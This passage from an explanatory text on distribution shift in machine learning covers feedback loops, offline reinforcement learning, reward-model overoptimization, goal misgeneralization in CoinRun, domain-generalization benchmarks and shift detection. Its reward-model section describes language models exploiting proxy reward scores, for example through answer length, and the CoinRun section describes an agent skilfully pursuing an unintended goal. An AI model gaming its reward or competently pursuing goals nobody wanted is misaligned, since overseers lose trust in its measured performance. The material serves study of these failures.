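If people respond abruptly, there may be no stable model. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who may randomize can still be calibrated, provided that the predictions affect only the outcomes and not the inputs. In this example, the forecaster could announce 0.49 and 0.5 half the time each. The outcomes would average 0.5, very close to the average forecast of 0.495.

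These forecasts are calibrated but useless, since they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Perdomo also proved that a calibrated forecast can have the highest loss of any forecast. For example, suppose people follow the forecast, so that the outcome is 1 if the forecast is above 0.5, 0 if it is below, and a coin flip if it is exactly 0.5. A forecast of 0.5 is then calibrated but as inaccurate as possible, while a forecast of 1 would always come true.

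Most experiments in this field are simulations. Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 borrowers and let simulated applicants adjust three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The simulation assumed that changing these features never changed whether someone defaulted, which may not be true of real borrowers. Liu and colleagues give the example of an applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings who learns that the bank's model penalizes debt more than it rewards savings. Using the savings to pay off half the debt raises the applicant's score but leaves their net worth the same. It might also make them more likely to repay, but a simulation that assumes no such effect cannot test this.

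Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that records how the data changed under different deployed models. Collecting one would mean deploying many models on real people, which could be expensive or unethical. But there is good evidence for one step of the loop. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, gave more than 80 people a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced clicks by more than half. A search engine that learns from clicks is therefore learning partly from its own earlier rankings. The experiment didn't include retraining, so it doesn't show the long-term result of repeating the loop.

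Generative models can form a similar loop when their output enters later training sets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining still converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

Feedback can also hide harm. Effective treatment can make a good medical model look inaccurate, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite error, in which a harmful model looks accurate. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer, then starts treating only the patients a model expects to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit more.

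Suppose that with treatment, 60 of 100 patients with slow tumors and 40 of 100 with fast ones survive for six months. Under the new policy, only 20 of those with fast tumors survive. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, even though its use had led to 20 more deaths within six months. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved, in a simple setting where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes.

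Retraining can worsen this kind of harm. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. The next version of the model trains on such deaths and predicts even lower survival for similar patients.

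### Policies learned from recorded data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible, usually by trial and error. Since trial and error can be dangerous or expensive, offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed record of the states, actions and rewards that an earlier policy produced. The new policy causes a distributional shift when it selects actions that are not in the record.

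In Q-learning, a common method, a network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + g × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where g is a discount factor slightly below 1. The action a is in the record, but the maximum covers every possible a′, including actions that nobody took in s′. The network can only extrapolate their values, and the maximum favors whichever action it overestimates the most.

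This happens even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is then 1 too high unless all ten are too low, which happens in one case in 1,024. The update passes this error back to the previous state, where a new maximum can add to it. If each step adds an error of 1 and g is 0.9, the total error approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A policy that learned by trial and error would take the overrated action, receive 0 and correct its estimate, but an offline policy can't do this before deployment.

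*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found that the actions with the highest learned values almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range, outside the region that the data covered. The recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the largest possible size. Layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales a network's internal values, did not prevent this. The networks seem to have extended upward trends in the data far beyond the recorded actions.

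Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, counters the problem by deliberately lowering the estimates for unrecorded actions. It adds a penalty to the training loss, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) gives as the average over recorded states of

log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action).

The first term is close to the highest value of any action in that state, so the penalty is large when some other action looks much better than the recorded one. If the recorded action has a value of 5 and the only alternative has a value of 8, the penalty is 3.05. Training on this penalty lowers the 8 and raises the 5 at the same rate. The recorded rewards keep the 5 from rising far, but nothing in the data keeps the 8 from falling.

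The penalty lowers the values of untried actions that are really better along with those that are overrated. A heavy penalty therefore keeps the policy close to the old one, while a light one leaves errors uncorrected. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers often give the penalty a fixed weight between 1 and 10, or let the algorithm adjust it during training. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024), Shimizu, Levine and colleagues try to be less pessimistic about actions close to the recorded ones, since neural networks interpolate much better than they extrapolate. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that methods of this kind lower the values of unfamiliar actions but don't account for errors in unfamiliar states.

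Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same chain of accumulating errors and uses CQL as a reference point.

### Reward models for language models

To train a language model on human preferences, developers often ask people to compare pairs of its answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the predicted reward. As training proceeds, the answers become less like the ones people compared. The reward model must then score answers outside its training distribution, and reinforcement learning favors the answers it scores too highly, much as taking the maximum in Q-learning favors actions with overestimated values.

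A reward model can be very accurate on ordinary answers and still fail in this way. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Someone who picks an answer at random will almost never see one of these. Someone who generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of generating at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000).

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without human raters. They treated the scores of one fixed "gold" reward model as the true quality and used it to label the training data for other reward models, called proxies. They then trained language models to raise a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. As a language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is

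R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55 the gain is back to zero, and after that the model is worse than it was before training. A developer who watched only the proxy's score could miss both the peak and the decline.

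Later work has extended this result to other training methods. Direct alignment methods train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. They found the same rise and fall, so the problem persists without a separate reward model. Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as Gao's formula. The evidence for a rise and fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

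Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length during training did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. Length is probably only one of several features that stop indicating quality when a model is heavily optimized for them.

The newest work suggests that developers still can't predict the peak reliably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons, and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. With such a rule, a developer could work out how many more ratings to buy. The measurements above also used AI models in place of people, and a reward model trained on human ratings may inherit mistakes that raters make consistently. The peak for human judgments could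 therefore come earlier or later than these curves suggest.

Developers can also collect new ratings on the model's current answers, much as DAgger collects an expert's actions for the states the current policy visits. This brings the new answers inside the reward model's training distribution, but further training moves the model's answers away from it again, so developers have to keep collecting ratings.

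### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Overrated actions and answers are errors in a model's estimates, but a policy can also fail under shift when the reward is correct and its skills are intact. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end of the level, often missing the coin.

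The experimenters start the shift by moving the coin, and the agent then adds to it. In training, touching the coin ended the level, so an agent that runs past the coin reaches states that training never included, such as standing at the far wall with the coin behind it.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skill would fall into lava or get stuck at the first unfamiliar obstacle. The difference matters for safety because a competent agent can carry out a long plan that nobody wanted, while an incompetent one usually achieves little.

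Scores alone don't distinguish the two failures. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it had been moved. A clumsy agent that was looking for the coin could get the same score. But a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, so in most cases the coin was probably just in the trained agent's path. The paper suggests that the extra 3.63 points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When this agent missed the coin, it went past it and kept moving to the right.

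Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by measuring how often their agents would have hit an invisible coin. The agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than the invisible one, even when the coin had always been at the end during training. The agents may have had a weak preference for the coin, or some other habit that brought them near it.

One reply is that the agent made no mistake, because "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level. On this view, CoinRun is a case of underspecification, like the images in which the digit and the vehicle always agreed, and the agent learned whichever rule was easier. Experiments that vary the coin's position support this. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin more often when it was randomly placed in more of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah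 and colleagues (2022) spread the coins over only the last 20% of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

The reply explains the failure well but doesn't make it easy to prevent. Shah and colleagues knew which two goals to separate, so they knew what to vary. In a more complex task, many goals may fit the training data equally well, and the developers may not have thought of the one the policy learned. Correcting the reward would not help either, because CoinRun's reward was already correct.

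The CoinRun agents learned from a single game, in which only the reward indicated that coins were worth having. A large language model also learns from text about what people want, which may rule out some unintended goals before any reward training begins. CoinRun shows that a policy can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in large language models.

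## Trials of training methods meant to withstand shift

The researchers who varied the coin's position in CoinRun already knew what would change. Training methods meant to withstand shift rely instead on an assumption, such as that the correct output for a given input never changes, or that some features predict equally well everywhere. Developers can rarely check the assumption before deployment, so much of the evidence on these methods comes from trials that compare them with ordinary training (ERM).

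### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift. It makes source examples stand in for target examples by counting some of them more than others. Let p(x) be the probability of an input under the source, q(x) its probability under the target, and L(x) the model's expected loss on it. The right weight is q(x)/p(x), because p(x) then cancels:

Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × L(x) = Σ q(x) × L(x).

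The left side is a weighted average over source data, which a developer can estimate, and the right side is the expected loss on the target.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled images, 90% taken by day and 10% at night, and the target data is half day and half night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If a model misclassifies 9 of the 900 day images and 20 of the 100 night images, its unweighted error is 2.9%. Its weighted error is (9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5)/1,000, or 10.5%, which is the error to expect on the target data.

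The weighted estimate is noisier because half of it depends on only 100 images. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Here it is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360, so weighting is roughly equivalent to discarding nearly two thirds of the data. With only one night image in the 1,000, that image would have a weight of 500 and the effective sample size would be 4. With none, p(x) is zero for every night image and the weight is undefined. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that such gaps in support are typical of the high-dimensional data, such as images, often used in modern machine learning.

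Computing the weights from a few features instead of the whole input can increase overlap. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) cites work by Maia Polo and Vicente showing that this can raise the effective sample size. The paper also found that ignoring a shift that matters leaves the model biased, while weighting for one that doesn't matter adds noise with no benefit.

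Weighting training examples changes what a model learns only if the model can't fit them all. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong in places, and the weights determine where. A large neural network can often fit every training example, so it faces no such trade-off. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. The effect also faded in a language model fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases.

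A result about linear classifiers suggests why. When a flat boundary can separate the classes perfectly, long training moves it toward the position farthest from the nearest examples on either side. That position depends on where the examples lie, so giving some of them more weight in training does not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a formal account of the effect for deep networks.

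Byrd and Lipton restored some of the effect of importance weighting with L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With L2 regularization, the effect of the weights depends on the strength of the penalty, which is unrelated to the target distribution. Developers can still weight held-out images to estimate a network's error on the target distribution, even if the same weights had no effect in training.

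### Correcting for new class frequencies

Under label shift, the weight is q(y)/p(y), so a developer needs only the class frequencies in the target. The developer can estimate them without target labels by using the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each output for each true class.

The medical test from the earlier example flags 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. Suppose it flags 14% of a new population. If a share π of that population has the disease, then 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.14, so π is 5%. For more classes, the same reasoning gives one equation for each output i:

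share of target inputs with output i = Σⱼ C(i, j) q(j),

where C(i, j) is the share of class j that gets output i on held-out source data. Solving these equations gives the target frequencies q(j).

At the clinic where half the patients were sick, the weights would be 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, for sick patients and 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, for healthy ones. Instead of retraining with these weights, the developer can adjust the model's predicted odds for the new prevalence, as before. This works even for a network that fits every training example, provided its probabilities were calibrated on the source.

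The estimate is less reliable when the classifier is weak. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, a one-point error in the share of people flagged becomes a 1.25-point error in π. With 60% for both, it becomes a 5-point error, and a test no better than chance gives no estimate. The method also depends on label shift being the only change. If the test wrongly flagged 15% of healthy people in the new population instead of 10%, it would flag 18.75% of everyone, and the developer would estimate a prevalence of 10.9%, more than twice the true figure.

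### Features that should hold in every domain

Invariance methods assume that some features of the input relate to the output in the same way in every domain, and try to make the model use only those. Domain-adversarial training, which matches the distribution of features in source and target, minimizes

source error + α × distance between the source and target features,

where α sets the balance between the two aims, and the network that tries to tell the domains apart measures the distance.

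Matched features can have opposite meanings in the two domains, as the theory of adaptation shows. Johansson and colleagues add that matching is often stricter than necessary. In the example with day and night images, the source already contains both kinds of image, but a feature that measures darkness has different distributions in source and target. Matching would therefore push the network to discard that feature, even though it might help the network interpret a dim shape as a pedestrian. Johansson and colleagues give examples of partly overlapping domains where training on the source alone does better, and propose instead measuring how much of the target the source fails to cover.

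Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Colored MNIST was built to test, allows the features to change in frequency. It requires that a single classifier on top of the features be the best one in every training domain. If φ computes the features and f is that classifier, IRM chooses φ and f to

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f ∘ φ), subject to f being optimal for φ in every training domain e,

where Rₑ is the error in domain e. In Colored MNIST, the best probability to assign after seeing the color is 0.8 in one training set and 0.9 in the other, so no single f can be optimal in both. The digit's shape is equally reliable in both, so it meets the requirement. If color had matched the label equally often in the two training sets, IRM would have had no reason to reject it.

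Requiring more invariance can also remove useful information. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a model can succeed in every domain only if it is optimal in each training domain and its features preserve all the information that stays predictive across domains. Methods that force features to match across domains can violate these conditions.

In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested alignment on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Aligning all the training domains with one another lowered a network's accuracy on domains not used in training from 89.1% to 87.1%. They also trained networks on rotated, colored digits from a growing number of domains, keeping the total amount of data fixed. As they added domains, accuracy fell from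 a peak of 67.7% to 59.8% under the strongest alignment, but only from 72.0% to 69.4% under the weakest.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the group-robust training for which Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, assumes that the target will be some new mixture of known groups. It chooses the model f that minimizes the largest group error,

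min over f of max over g of R_g(f),

where R_g is the error in group g. During training, the algorithm keeps increasing the weight of groups with larger errors. In Waterbirds, a model that misclassifies every training image of a waterbird on land adds just 1.2 points to its average error, but its worst-group error is 100%.

No mixture of the groups can have a higher error than the worst group. A low worst-group error therefore protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but not against a group absent from training, such as birds photographed in the snow. The method also needs group labels, so someone must have thought of the background as a problem and recorded it for every training image.

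Group DRO has the same weakness as importance weighting in large networks. Once a network fits every training image, each group's training error is zero, so the objective is equally low for robust and fragile models. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularization or early stopping.

### Ordinary training as the baseline

Until 2020, most developers of such methods tested them under their own conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare ERM and eight specialized methods under the same conditions. In each test, they hid one domain, trained on the others, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table shows accuracy on the hidden domains for ERM and four of the specialized methods, with settings chosen on held-out data from the training domains.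 CORAL, an alignment method, matches the means and covariances of features across domains.

| Method | Average over seven datasets | DomainNet only |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 41.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 41.8% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 38.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 35.7% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 33.7% |

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" found that no method beat the average accuracy of empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training method, by more than one percentage point under any of three rules for choosing settings. ERM also beat the best published results on all four datasets where the paper compared them, such as 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. The paper suggests that this may have come from a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning, and notes that the specialized methods might also improve with the same advantages.

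DomainNet alone accounts for most of the average deficit of IRM and group DRO. It includes very crude drawings, and group DRO may have given much of its training weight to this domain, which is hard for any model. On the camera-trap photographs, however, the best specialized method beat ERM by about two points.

### What newer comparisons find

Some newer methods do beat ERM on the same datasets. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports gains over ERM of 3.5 points on DomainNet, 2.7 on VLCS (a set of four photograph collections) and 5.9 on the camera-trap photographs. Earlier methods had already achieved most of this improvement, as its lead over the best of them was only 0.4 to 0.8 points. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching* (2026), the largest gain over ERM on DomainNet was about one point.

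Averaging several models has been one of the more successful approaches. Vuong and colleagues report that ensembles, and methods such as SWAD that average a network's parameters over many training steps, beat ERM by a large margin. They attribute this to several models together preserving more of the predictive information than one does.

Nguyen and colleagues reported one of the larger recent gains. Their method divides part of a network into six "experts" and aligns only the domains that each expert handles. It averaged 66.2% over four datasets, compared with 61.9% for ERM on the same base network, a transformer called DeiT-S. Training took about 12 times as long as ERM on ResNet-50.

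On PACS, their full method beat ERM by 4.7 points. Adding the experts and training them in the ordinary way gained 2.9 of those points, and the new objective added the other 1.8. Replacing ResNet-50 with DeiT-S raised ERM's average by 2.1 points, as much as the best specialized method they listed for ResNet-50 did. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) likewise cites work by Teterwak and colleagues that substantially improved ERM with modern training practices. Comparing a new method with a 2020 version of ERM may therefore credit the method with gains that came from general progress in training.

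*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026) is the largest benchmark on combined inputs such as video and sound. It compared ERM with eight specialized methods by training 7,402 networks, again using the training domains to choose settings.

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
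| Actions by people, animals and cartoon characters | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Faults in electric motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

The benchmark's summary describes the gains over ERM as marginal, which fits the first two rows but not the kitchens or the motors. It also emphasizes that no method was best everywhere. MBCD, for example, came first on the kitchen videos and last on the motors. A developer who only wants to beat ERM has an easier choice, because three of the eight methods had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten main comparisons. These covered the four tasks and several combinations of video, sound and motion. One of the three methods, MOOSA, trains the network on extra tasks such as predicting one type of input from another.

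Every method still fell well short of a model trained on the target. Accuracy also depended heavily on the variety of the training data. When the networks were trained on motors in only one operating condition, every method's accuracy in one of the other conditions was between 2% and 18%.

### Hidden confounding as an explanation

In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer a general reason why ERM is so hard to beat. They argue that the relation invariance methods look for often does not exist in the recorded data, because an unrecorded factor influences both the inputs and the output and differs between domains (hidden confounding).

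One of their examples is predicting which US households receive food stamps, where a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives the benefit. The invented figures below show how this can cause a model to make wrong predictions.

| | Higher-income households | Lower-income households |
|---|---|---|
| State A | 30% of 800 receive food stamps | 50% of 200 |
| State B | 5% of 200 | 15% of 800 |
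| Both states | 25% of 1,000 | 22% of 1,000 |

In both states, poorer households are more likely to receive food stamps, but in the pooled data richer households are, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A model given only income learns the wrong relation, and no single relation between income and food stamps fits both states. Local rents don't cause anyone to receive food stamps, but they may indicate which state's policies apply, so a model that also has rents can learn a separate relation for each state. ERM can use rents this way, whereas an invariance method may discard them because they differ between states.

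This would explain an earlier finding by Nastl and Hardt. On 16 datasets, models using every available input did better, both in and out of distribution, than models restricted to likely causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight datasets. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Clear causes only | Clear and arguable causes | All inputs |
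|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (ERM) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network (ERM) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

Most of the gain came from adding inputs that are arguably causes. Adding the remaining inputs helped the trees very little and slightly harmed the neural network, so these results only weakly support the claim that non-causal inputs help. The gap between ERM and IRM is also hard to interpret, because the figures average five random settings per method instead of using tuned ones.

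The evidence that hidden confounding is common has a more serious problem. Reddy and colleagues infer the confounding from finding covariate, label and concept shift together in all eight datasets. They measure concept shift as the information that the label shares with the domain once the inputs are known, and report values of about 2 for seven datasets. But the label in these tasks is binary, so it can't carry more than 1 bit of information, and the estimates must be wrong. All three kinds of shift may still be present, but causes other than hidden confounding could produce them.

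The 2025 version's proof also assumes that, when the inputs cause the outcome, knowing the outcome does not reduce the information the inputs give about the domain. This assumption fails if input and outcome nearly always match, because the input then adds almost no information once the outcome is known. The conference version, *When Shift Happens* (2026), still presents as proven the claim that generalization under hidden confounding requires relations specific to each domain. The food-stamp example shows that this can be true, but a proxy can also mislead. In a third state with State A's rents and State B's policies, a model that relied on rents would apply the wrong relation.

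### Pretraining, augmentation and careful fine-tuning

Another approach is to widen the training data until it includes examples similar to the target data. In the multimodal benchmark, the largest version of CLIP tested scored 91.1% on the actions of people, animals and cartoon characters without training on the task, while the best specialized method scored 71.0%. On the kitchen videos, the best of five general pretrained models scored 39.7%, well below ERM's 59.8%. Pretraining on web data helps with cartoons, which are common online, but helps much less with distinguishing similar hand movements filmed from the cook's point of view.

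Data augmentation widens the training set by altering its images, for instance with random crops, flips and color changes. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way to remove features. If training randomly recolors each digit in Colored MNIST, color no longer predicts the label and the network has to use shape. They ruled out augmentation on that dataset because the developer would be relying on knowing exactly what will change. Such knowledge is welcome in real applications, but an augmentation chosen without it may leave the spurious feature in place.

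Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on their own task, which can make it less robust. When Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, it lost most of its effective robustness. Fine-tuning optimizes only for performance on the new dataset, so it can overwrite features that would have been useful elsewhere. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) found that with several existing methods, out-of-distribution accuracy fell further as fine-tuning continued.

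Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how much CLIP's internal features change. They used a similarity score that is 1 when two models represent images identically, apart from rotation and scale. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the features down into recognizable concepts such as "ladder", and counted how many of the original concepts remained active.

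| Model | Similarity to original CLIP | Original concepts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 19% |
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | 0.83 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on feature changes | 1.00 | 67% |

WiSE-FT fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, then averages each parameter with its original value. With a share a for the fine-tuned model, the result is

a × fine-tuned parameters + (1 − a) × original parameters.

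Averaging the two models' features instead gave a similarity of only 0.67. The method in the last row adds the penalty λ‖r − r₀‖² during training, where r and r₀ are an image's new and original features and λ sets the penalty's strength.

A model without any fine-tuning would score 1.00 for similarity, so a high score doesn't by itself make a model robust or useful. But Morelli and colleagues report that even this simple penalty recovers most of the lost robustness. Their own method also penalizes the use of concepts that were inactive in the original model, and it matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and its shifted versions.

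In *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that existing penalties on changes to a model's parameters, features or outputs do not preserve robustness in every version of CLIP. They instead compare the fine-tuned and original models' predictions on training images altered heavily to stand in for unfamiliar data, and report improvements on all four versions they tested. This approach depends on the altered images at least roughly resembling the real shift, and on the original model being right about them.

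### Choosing settings without seeing the target

Every method here has settings to choose, such as α in domain-adversarial training or the share a in WiSE-FT. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing them. The table shows the results on Colored MNIST, averaged over its three domains, with each held out in turn.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
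| One whole training domain at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Labelled examples from the target domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only in the last row. In the original version of the task, color predicts the label better than shape does on the training domains, so choosing settings by accuracy on held-out examples from those domains tends to select ones under which IRM fails. Holding out a whole domain is closer to the real problem of predicting on an unseen domain, but here it leaves only one domain for training, and IRM needs at least two.

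Choosing settings on target data reveals which models rely on color, which is information the method is meant to do without. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method only 20 evaluations on target data and still did not consider this a valid way to compare methods. They recommend treating a method as incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings without target data. A developer who has labelled target examples can use them to choose settings, but could also train on them, so a fair comparison would give ERM the same examples.

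## Trials of detecting shift and updating models after deployment

Once a model is in use, its developers can observe the target inputs instead of guessing what they will look like. The correct outputs usually come later or not at all, so monitoring starts with the inputs and the model's predictions. The hard part is judging from these whether the model has become less accurate, and deciding what to do if it has.

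### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test measures whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. For a single number, such as a patient's age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It takes the share of old cases at or below each value z, F_old(z), and the same share of new cases, F_new(z), and finds the largest gap:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

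The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's patients were under 65 and only 30% of this month's are, D for age is at least 0.10. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large when both samples come from the same distribution. A monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a cutoff such as 0.05.

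Images and patient records contain many numbers. A monitor can test each one separately and divide the cutoff by the number of tests, which keeps the extra tests from producing extra false alarms. But separate tests miss changes in how features combine. If height and weight each keep the same distribution, but the tall patients are now the light ones, no test of a single feature will find anything. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical cases and near 0 for very different ones:

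MMD² = average similarity of two old cases + average similarity of two new cases − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new case.

If both samples come from the same distribution, pairs with one point from each sample are about as similar as pairs from within a single sample, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the monitor shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large as the real one.

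Developers can also train a domain classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, that accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so 54% is good evidence of a shift. The cases that the classifier most confidently labels as new also help people see what has changed.

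In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images they had altered in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The table shows how often three of the methods detected a shift, averaged over all the alterations.

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
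| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the predicted probabilities worked best on average, and it needs no extra model because the deployed classifier already produces them. But its detection rate varied widely between alterations. With 10,000 images, it detected heavy noise every time and slight noise only 10% of the time. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated some of these experiments and found that adversarial changes, which an attacker designs to fool the model, were especially hard to detect when they affected only a small share of the images.

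### Why an alarm does not show harm

With enough data, a two-sample test detects differences that are too small to matter. Suppose a hospital compares 100,000 old cases with 100,000 new ones, and the average of some feature has moved by 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error of the difference is √(1/100,000 + 1/100,000), or 0.0045, so the z-score is about 4.5. Chance would produce a difference this large only about once in 100,000 comparisons. But if the feature is age, with a standard deviation of 20 years, the new patients are only five months older on average. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the same change would have a z-score of 0.45, and the test would not detect it.

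Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a real shift between MNIST's official training and test images. Many of the images that stood out were sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift did not noticeably harm the classifier.

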